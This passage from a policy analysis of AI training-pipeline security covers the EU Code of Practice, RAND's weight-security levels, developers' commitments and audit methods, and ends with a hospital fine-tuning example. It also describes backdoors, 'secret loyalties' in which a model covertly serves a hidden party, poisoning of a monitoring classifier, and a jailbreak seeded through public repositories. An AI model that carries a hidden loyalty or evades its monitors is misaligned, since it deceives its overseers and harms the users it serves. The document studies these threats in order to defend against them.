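where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments took about $2\times10^{22}$, or a five-hundredth of the threshold. The best evidence on poisoning thus comes from models far smaller than the ones this article regulates.

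Developers of models above the threshold must keep an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that from August 2026 the Commission's enforcement powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls. The Commission can also fine these developers up to the same limits. The July amendments gave its AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

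The EU published a voluntary code in July 2025 that explains how to meet the duty. Companies that don't sign can show compliance in other ways. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), each developer sets a Security Goal naming the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The developer therefore has some discretion over whether to plan for attacks by a foreign intelligence service, but it must take the model's current and expected capabilities into account.

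The Code then lists 25 security objectives, each with a measure. These are some of them:

| Objective | Measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every copy of the weights | A secure register of all devices and locations that hold them |
| Stop unauthorised copying | Alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
| Protect stored weights | Encryption with at least 256-bit security |
| Prevent unnecessary access | A check at least every six months on which people and programs have permission |
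| Keep out hostile recruits | Background checks on people who could read or write unreleased weights |
| Stop a model from copying itself out | Sandboxes |
| Reduce sabotage of training | Checks of the training data for signs of tampering |
| Find gaps | Frequent attacks by the company's own testers |

A developer may replace most of these measures with alternatives that achieve the same objectives, but must justify the changes in a report to the AI Office.

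Only one of the 25 objectives specifically addresses sabotage of training, and its measure is among the hardest to carry out because carefully crafted poisoned data can get past filters. The list does not include hashes or signatures for checkpoints, which are much easier to use. Sabotage receives little attention because the commitment itself concerns risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft.

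One exemption reflects the same focus on theft. The Code's security commitment does not cover models that are less capable than some model anyone can download. This is sensible for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing something worse than a free alternative, but less so for tampering, since a backdoor in the weaker model could harm a bank that uses it as much as one in a stronger model.

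Under the Code, the commitment also ends when the developer publishes the weights, so K2-Horizon's developers would have no further duties under it once the weights were online. Customers would still need a way to check that their copies were genuine.

### RAND's five security levels

The Code suggests that developers compare their security measures with relevant guidance, such as *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), when they report those measures to the AI Office. The RAND report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a system can probably withstand. For the report, RAND interviewed 32 specialists, including government security staff and employees of AI companies.

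They collected 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. With the specialists' help, they scored how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). If $f(v,k)$ is the score of attack $v$ for attackers of class $k$, defences against it generally belong in level

$$\text{level}(v)=\min\{k : f(v,k)>1\}$$

which is the lowest level where the attack becomes a realistic threat. The researchers then adjusted the result with the specialists. Each level also includes all the measures of the levels below it.

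| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor logins, logs of who used sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, NIST's secure development practices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
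| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, SLSA Level 3 for all software |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production |

The measures apply to training clusters as well as finished models. At SL2, researchers could not keep checkpoints on their laptops. At SL3, they could resume a run or test its results through an approved program, but could not open the checkpoint file. SL2 does not cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level, so a company that met it would have no assurance of protection against someone like the ByteDance intern.

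SL4 adds confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated in a processor's memory while a program uses it. It was not ready for production when RAND wrote, but the specialists overwhelmingly agreed it was the right next step. It should also hinder attacks like Eclypsium's, which edited weights in memory.

A hardware limit on outgoing data works because weights are so large. If a cluster could send out only 100 kilobytes a second, copying the 758 gigabytes of K2-Horizon's largest model would take about 88 days. Some of the specialists considered such limits very useful and cheap, while others thought they would interfere with legitimate work without stopping thieves.

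RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer fails against a given attacker with probability $p$, and the layers fail independently, all $n$ fail with probability $p^n$. With $p=0.1$, that is 1% for two layers and 0.01% for four. But one stolen credential can open several layers, as the account owner's token did in the second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026.

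According to RAND, no company could reach SL5 in 2024, and the specialists disagreed on what it would take. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously slow down the most capable states. The specialists agreed much more about the lower levels. RAND presents the lists as a guide for security teams rather than a standard, so a company cannot get a certificate for SL3.

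### Where developers stand

RAND has not published a company-by-company assessment. Its follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the levels to a developer's research ideas, which can leak in a conversation or on a visible screen. It offers a cautious guess that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" measures from the lower levels.

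Two other estimates, neither based on an audit, are similar. In a talk summarised as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security staff put most labs at SL2 or SL3 and said that reaching SL5 could take five years of research. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

The essay also lists recent lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026 the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. In April, unauthorised users used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Using a model without permission is far less serious than stealing its weights, but SL3 is meant to deal with this kind of borrowed access.

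The companies' commitments differ in how much they specify:

- **Anthropic** publishes a roadmap with security goals for roughly the next year. Its risk report of February 2026 describes machines that run only approved programs, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits outgoing data, but through the network rather than through hardware, as SL4 requires.
- **OpenAI**'s Preparedness Framework, as it stood in spring 2026, required extra safeguards during development for any model that had reached its "Critical" level of capability, or that the company expected to. This applied even if OpenAI never released the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found the details vague or missing.
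- **Google DeepMind**'s Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 form, recommended security roughly in line with SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. It reserved SL4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement.

OpenAI's rule on unreleased models is useful because these can be a company's most dangerous models. Researchers keep versions without safeguards and versions they have deliberately trained to misbehave. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies list all such models and, by default, protect the riskier ones more strongly than their public models. It also points out that a variant built for internal research may never go through the tests that would trigger OpenAI's rule.

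Anthropic's approved-programs rule would stop an intruder from running an unknown program. It might not have stopped the LiteLLM malware, which was Python code and so ran inside the Python interpreter, a program every training team has to approve.

It is hard to hold companies to such promises, as many are too vague for anyone to tell whether they have been kept. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' frameworks on risk management in general, including security. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied each competitor's best practice would have scored 54%, and much of the shortfall is therefore the companies' choice.

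*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), by a different RAND team, examines ways to enforce security in the United States. It draws on seven existing security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemicals and health care, and concludes that legally binding standards with inspections would achieve the most security and cost companies the most. An industry certificate would be cheaper but probably weaker, and self-regulation would leave security uneven. Article 55 is binding, but its term "adequate" is much less definite than the standards Mitch and colleagues describe.

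### Hidden loyalties

RAND's security levels address the theft of model weights. The 2024 report excludes training data poisoning because it is unlikely to help anyone steal weights, and says that protecting a model's integrity is important but outside its scope. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that this has left a gap. Theft has a well-known framework and companies have a financial reason to keep their services running, but nobody had mapped the threats to integrity or defined levels of protection against them.

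Banerjee and Aarne's greatest long-term concern is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person, company or government. An ordinary backdoor is activated by a trigger, but a model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would work out for itself when it could help that party and when it should behave normally. For example, it might write slightly weaker security code for a rival country's agencies or give worse advice to the party's opponents. They judged that models of the time lacked the awareness and planning ability for this, but might soon gain them.

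Simpler versions already work in experiments. However, an attacker's training might teach the model something too broad. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post from May 2026, gives the hypothetical example of an attacker who tries to make a model loyal to North Korea's leader and gets one that praises dictators in general, which testers would notice. The post finds little evidence that this problem would stop an attacker, since the planted loyalties in two recent studies did not spread to other behaviour.

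The people in charge could plant a loyalty, as foreign agents could. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security rules, describe unusual access as a business need and influence any internal investigation. RAND's SL4 includes vetting investors and others in positions of influence, and having a security team with the power to put security first. Those measures would help, though a security team may hesitate to investigate the chief executive who appointed it.

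An attacker might also corrupt the systems that monitor the model. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites research in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to backdoor a classifier that screens a model's conversations. The classifier otherwise worked nearly as well as before, so testers would probably have missed the change.

*AI Integrity* is less convincing when it claims that such attacks already happen. As proof, it cites a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code repositories and later got DeepSeek's R1 model to ignore its safety rules. Without a copy of R1 trained on the same data minus Pliny's text, it is hard to know how much the text contributed. Semgrep found no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in a widely used open model.

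Banerjee and Aarne also consider direct changes to weights fairly easy to detect, because such changes leave obvious traces or make the model suddenly worse. This is true of random noise or weights set to zero, but not of targeted edits like the one Stojaczyk and Tinoco made. Banerjee and Aarne do worry about an attacker swapping a whole checkpoint for a poisoned one, and recommend signing checkpoints to prevent this.

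### Could integrity have levels too?

Nobody seems to have published a numbered scale for integrity to match RAND's. The proposals so far are lists of defences and research tasks. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, a post from October 2025, sorts the ways to plant a loyalty by where the attacker acts: pretraining data, fine-tuning, or the standing instructions that a company gives its model. Banerjee and Aarne propose four kinds of defence:

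1. Secure the machines, with strict access rules, logs that nobody can alter and a programme against insider threats.
2. Audit the data, by filtering it and recording where it came from.
3. Test the model, both through its behaviour and by examining its weights.
4. Monitor the model in use and block harmful actions, on the assumption that the other defences may have failed.

They also want NIST to write voluntary guidance on protecting models throughout development, and US intelligence agencies to test developers' defences by attacking them.

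RAND's method of assigning defences to security levels would be awkward to apply to data poisoning. It puts each defence in the lowest level whose attackers can carry out the attack it is meant to stop. Stealing weights from a well-run cluster takes skill, so the hardest defences against theft are in the highest levels. Anyone can publish a web page, so defences against poisoned pretraining data would belong in level 1, even though no reliable defence exists. A company could therefore protect its cluster from foreign spies and still fail level 1.

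A scale could avoid this by rating each route separately. A developer might then be rated strong against changes to its checkpoints but weak against poisoned web pages. Separate ratings would be less convenient than a single number, but a customer would learn more from them.

Defenders of RAND's levels can reply that many of the safeguards against theft also protect integrity. Reducing the number of people with access to the weights, running insider-threat programmes and requiring approval by several people all help against both thieves and saboteurs. SL3 requires machines to be compared frequently with a clean reference configuration, which could expose an altered copy of PyTorch. SL4 requires SLSA Level 3, which makes it harder to slip malicious code into a software build. The Code of Practice's background checks explicitly cover people with write access.

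This reply is largely right for attacks from inside the cluster, if companies apply the rules to writing as well as reading. An approval rule that covers only copying would let one engineer replace a checkpoint without anyone else's approval. The reply is much weaker for attackers who never enter the cluster, such as a web publisher or a dishonest data contractor, because limits on outgoing data don't block the data they send in.

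Some measures against theft could make tampering easier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting research ideas: each person gets only the information they need, so a leak reveals less. But if only three people know everything in a model's fine-tuning data, only the other two could notice if one of them added something. A developer could reduce this problem by having a small, separate team review the data, with full read access but no permission to change it.

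## Which controls answer which attacks

No framework covers every attack on a training pipeline. The table below pairs each attack with the control that best addresses it. "Requires" here means that the document's wording is binding on anyone who adopts it, though adoption is usually voluntary.

| Attack | Best control | What the documents say | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web data | Filters, plus a dated record and hash of each source | ETSI requires records of public sources. The EU's Code of Practice asks for tampering checks, and SP 800-218A recommends them. The AI RMF's core does not name poisoning. | Weak: filters miss well-written poison, and records help only afterwards |
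| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Second labels from independent people | ETSI requires data checks, and SP 800-218A recommends them. ISO/IEC 42001 has a provenance control that companies may leave out. | Weak: second labels should expose crude sabotage, but filters have failed against subtle poison |
| Malicious package | Pinned versions with hashes, and a few days' delay | SP 800-53's moderate baseline requires integrity checks and an approved configuration. RAND recommends SLSA Level 3 at SL4. | Strong: pinning protected users in the LiteLLM attack of March 2026 |
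| Malicious model file | The safetensors format | SP 800-218A recommends safer formats, at low priority. | Strong against hidden code, none against a backdoor in the weights |
| Cluster intrusion | Narrow permissions for every person and program | SP 800-53's moderate baseline and ETSI require them. RAND and the Code of Practice ask for similar limits. | Moderate: a read-only key limited the damage at Cursor |
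| Insider sabotage | A second person's approval for changes to data, code and checkpoints | SP 800-218A and RAND's SL3 recommend approval by several people. The Code of Practice asks for background checks. ISO/IEC 27090 largely leaves insiders out. | Limited: there is one clear public case, and stolen accounts can supply both approvals |
| Hardware tampering | Confidential computing | RAND recommends it at SL4. SP 800-53's high baseline requires other tamper protection. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile refers only to standard practice. | Very weak: nobody seems to have tested it against tampering during training |

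The frameworks cover malicious packages and cluster intrusions best. Both are ordinary security problems, so the frameworks could reuse controls that companies have applied to other software for years. The weak point is adoption, since many LiteLLM users were still installing whatever version was newest.

The control for malicious model files is at least as strong, but the documents don't cover it enough. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 1,624 known vulnerabilities in machine learning frameworks such as PyTorch and names malicious model files as the main risk there.

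Poisoned web data and hardware tampering are the worst covered. Several documents tell developers to check their data for poison, but this advice is of little use without a check that works. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested six defences on malware detectors that learn from other companies' antivirus labels. Five removed the most suspicious 5% of samples in each class, and the sixth trained five models on separate parts of the data. None consistently stopped the attack, because the poisoned samples were valid programs that looked normal to the detector.

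A plausible defence against hardware tampering exists, but few documents call for it. This gap is less urgent for most organisations because an attacker first needs deep access to a machine.

### Studies that measure the gaps

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, tried to put numbers on such gaps. They audited NIST's AI RMF, a risk toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. The audit had three steps:

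1. Five researchers read each document line by line and flagged any passage that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written.
2. They rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two.
3. Four industry experts reviewed some of the concerns, mainly the most serious, and the team dropped any that fewer than three of them accepted.

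The scores do not show how many attacks a document covers, because the researchers did not check each document against a list of attacks. The last column below comes from the counts in the paper's discussion of each document.

| Document | Concerns | Average risk score (maximum 20) | "Unaddressed" risks, as published | Share of concerns rated high or extremely high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 10.54 | 69% | 63% |
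| ALTAI | 28 | 9.21 | 75% | 61% |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 10.10 | 80% | 63% |

The last two columns differ, but they should match because the paper's formula counts a concern as unaddressed whenever the researchers rated it high or extremely high. The recalculated shares are almost identical across the three documents, so they do not support the published ranking. The paper's discussion also gives a third figure for NIST, 56%.

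Two other headline scores mean less than they seem to. Madhavan and colleagues sorted the concerns into categories by cause, such as ambiguous wording. Their index of exposure to attack multiplies each category's share of the concerns by its share of the total risk, then adds up the results. If the two shares are about equal, the index is just a sum of squares. ALTAI had 19, 5 and 4 concerns in three categories, which gives

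$$\frac{19^2+5^2+4^2}{28^2}\approx 0.51$$

This is exactly the published score, the worst of the three. The index therefore measures how unevenly the concerns fall into categories, which has little to do with attackers. The average "root cause" score is even less informative. The categories' shares of risk always add up to 1, so their average is 1 divided by the number of categories. ALTAI scored 0.33 because it had three categories, and the other two documents scored 0.25 because they had four.

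Scoring a document by its shortcomings favours documents that say less, and better arithmetic would not fix this. A blank page would get a perfect score because it has no passages to flag, and a longer document gives auditors more to flag. The core of the AI RMF never mentions backdoors, but under this method that omission need not worsen its score. Each audit also treats its document as an organisation's only guidance, although NIST, for example, refers readers elsewhere for advice on stolen weights.

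The study's broader finding, that the documents are vague, is still believable. The researchers agreed closely on what to flag, and one of their examples is NIST's undefined phrase "acceptable limits". Pillitteri and Vassilev, who work at NIST, make a similar complaint in slides that describe existing guidelines as "often very high-level".

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that a security standard has to settle which parts of a system need protection, what threatens them, and how much protection is adequate for each. The frameworks for training pipelines cover the first two fairly well, but they seldom specify how much protection is enough, apart from RAND's levels and a few specific rules.

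Part of the reason is that nobody can measure a model's security directly. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning points out that software security had the same problem, and moved over about 30 years from testing finished programs to judging how companies build them. Process-based AI frameworks are taking the same approach, but a good process is weaker evidence of security when the developer cannot inspect the result.

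### What practitioners have seen

In the earliest large survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 139 people who work with machine learning. 17% said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system, but most of the descriptions were vague or concerned ordinary crime, such as data breaches and cryptocurrency mining.

Only two people (1.4%) described poisoning. One wrote vaguely of systems that somebody had retrained to give false outputs. The other reported that a partner company's employees who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, which made the models worse.

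Fourteen respondents considered poisoning irrelevant because outsiders could not reach their data, and eight doubted that anyone would bother. The first reason is weak because the saboteurs in the labelling case had legitimate access.

Grosse and colleagues also asked how many protective measures each organisation had, from a list that included documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. Organisations had more measures if they had experienced attacks, expected them, or had used machine learning for longer. It is unclear whether the attacks prompted the measures, since a company with better monitoring may notice more attacks.

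Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that 26% of about 3,000 UK and US security managers said in 2025 that their organisations had suffered data poisoning. That is nearly 19 times the share in the 2022 survey.

Most of the increase probably isn't real, though some of it could be. Many companies use AI without training it, so a quarter of companies could hardly have had their training data poisoned. Some respondents may have counted a chatbot repeating a false web page as poisoning. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) notes that ISMS.online, which sells a compliance platform, commissioned the poll. Grosse and colleagues asked people to describe what had happened, which makes imprecise claims easier to spot.

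Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed only 12 professionals. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Their suggested defences included filtering training data, training engineers in security and hiring people to attack the system. About two-thirds thought security measures could affect a model's accuracy, which may help explain why some teams avoid them.

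How worried people seem depends heavily on the survey question. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 52% named data exposure as their top concern and only 10% named data poisoning, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*. In a survey by the security company Darktrace, where respondents could evidently choose several concerns, 34% chose risks to a model's integrity, such as poisoning. The 3,934 leaders surveyed by the consultancy PwC felt less ready for attacks on AI systems than for any other cyber threat, according to *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026).

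The 2022 survey shows the same effect within one group. Only seven of the 139 respondents mentioned poisoning when asked an open question about their biggest security challenge. After reading descriptions of several attacks, the group rated poisoning among the most relevant.

Recent figures on defences are mostly about policies and preparation:

- In a European survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 45% of organisations cited the EU AI Act as a framework they use and 26% cited NIST. Another 26% followed none.
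- Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, reports that 71% of organisations had never practised responding to an AI incident.
- In a survey reported by CIO Influence, 63% of organisations had security controls for AI, but 52% were not fully confident that those controls would detect a compromised system.

There is some evidence that basic security helps. Kroll, a consultancy that sells security services, found AI-related incidents at 89% of organisations with very weak security and 54% of those with very strong security. But "AI-related incident" covers far more than attacks on training, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

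### Is poisoning rare, or does it go unnoticed?

Confirmed cases of deliberate poisoning are rare, even though experiments have shown many ways to do it. Either few people try it, or victims seldom find out.

The best argument that poisoning is rare is that most attackers have better options. The criminals behind the LiteLLM and ShadowRay attacks seem to have preferred credentials and computing power, which they could sell or use at once. A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if somebody deploys the model and the attacker can later reach it.

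Poisoning may be harder than experiments suggest. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) found that researchers often assume attackers can reach a larger share of the training data than they could in practice. It also concluded that nobody knows how many organisations are vulnerable.

A lack of reports could also mean that backdoors have stayed hidden, as their makers intended. Suppose that $n$ attacks have taken place and that each has an independent chance $d$ of becoming public. The chance that all of them stay secret is

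$$(1-d)^n$$

If half of all attacks became public, the chance that five or more all stayed secret would be less than 5%, so a lack of public reports would be good evidence that there had been few attacks. If only 1% became public, there would be about a 5% chance that 300 attacks all stayed secret. Nobody knows the true share, $d$, but for a well-made backdoor it is probably much closer to 1% than to 50%.

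Victims may also mistake poisoning for an accident. One of Grosse and colleagues' respondents described a malware detector that got worse because a single family of malware had flooded its training data. The cause was a badly configured filter, but the symptoms resembled an attack. A company that mistook a real attack for this kind of error would fix its filter and not report the attack.

Even an incident that somebody notices may not appear in the statistics. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) call for clear standards for classifying AI-specific weaknesses. Trend Micro lists 755 vulnerabilities in AI data pipelines, but that figure counts flaws that could let an attacker in, not poisoned datasets.

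The two explanations probably apply to different attacks. Poison that makes a model worse at everything should show up in ordinary tests, so the lack of reports suggests that serious cases are uncommon. But the lack of reports is very weak evidence that hidden backdoors are uncommon. Known motives suggest that ordinary criminals seldom plant them, but this reasoning does not cover foreign intelligence services or resentful employees, who may want something other than quick money.

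Searching for evidence of attacks is more informative than relying on a lack of reported ones. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs of earlier attacks and found nothing convincing. Similar searches of the datasets used to train language models would do more to settle whether attacks have occurred than another opinion poll.

### A hospital that fine-tunes an open model

Suppose that a hospital wants a model to flag X-ray reports that need urgent follow-up. It downloads an open-weight model from a well-known developer and pays a contractor to label 10,000 old reports as "urgent" or "routine". It should adopt these five controls first:

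1. **Isolate the training machine.** The hospital should block the machine's connections to the internet during training and give each account only the access it needs. This comes first because patient records are what a thief is most likely to want, and isolation limits the harm from a bad package, a bad model file or a stolen password. People with legitimate access remain a risk, as does malicious code that alters the model without sending anything out.
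2. **Fix and check the files.** It should download the weights as safetensors, compare their hash with the one the developer publishes, and pin every software package by hash. These steps are cheap and have the best evidence behind them. A backdoor that was already in the developer's release would remain.
3. **Record who labelled each report.** The contractor should supply a code for each labeller, and the hospital should hash the labels on delivery. If one labeller later proves dishonest, the hospital can remove that person's work and retrain. The record does not show whether a label is right.
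4. **Label a sample again.** A clinician should relabel 500 random reports without seeing the contractor's answers. The only detailed case of poisoning in Grosse and colleagues' survey involved labellers, and a wrong "routine" could delay a patient's treatment. A handful of bad labels would probably escape.
5. **Test the finished model on the hospital's own cases.** Hospital staff should label a separate set of reports that the contractor never sees. After release, a clinician should keep checking some of the reports that the model calls routine. These checks may expose faults that survived fine-tuning, but not a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the reports.

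The first two controls address attacks that criminals already carry out. The other three address poisoning, which has fewer real cases and weaker defences.

The fourth control works much better with the records from the third. Suppose ten people each label 1,000 reports, and one of them deliberately mislabels 200. If honest experts disagree on 5% of reports, the clinician would expect about 25 honest disagreements in a sample of 500, and the sabotage would raise the total to about 35. Chance alone can add nearly ten disagreements, so the hospital might not notice the sabotage.

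Comparing the labellers individually makes the sabotage obvious. Each labeller produced about 50 of the sampled reports, so an honest one would have two or three disagreements, while the saboteur would have about 12.

The hospital could catch even a handful of bad labels by paying for a second label on every report, but that would roughly double the cost. A cheaper option is to get a second label only for reports that mention a dangerous finding, such as a possible tumour, but that the contractor marked "routine".

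A backdoor scan can wait until the hospital has a reason for suspicion, such as a break-in at the developer.
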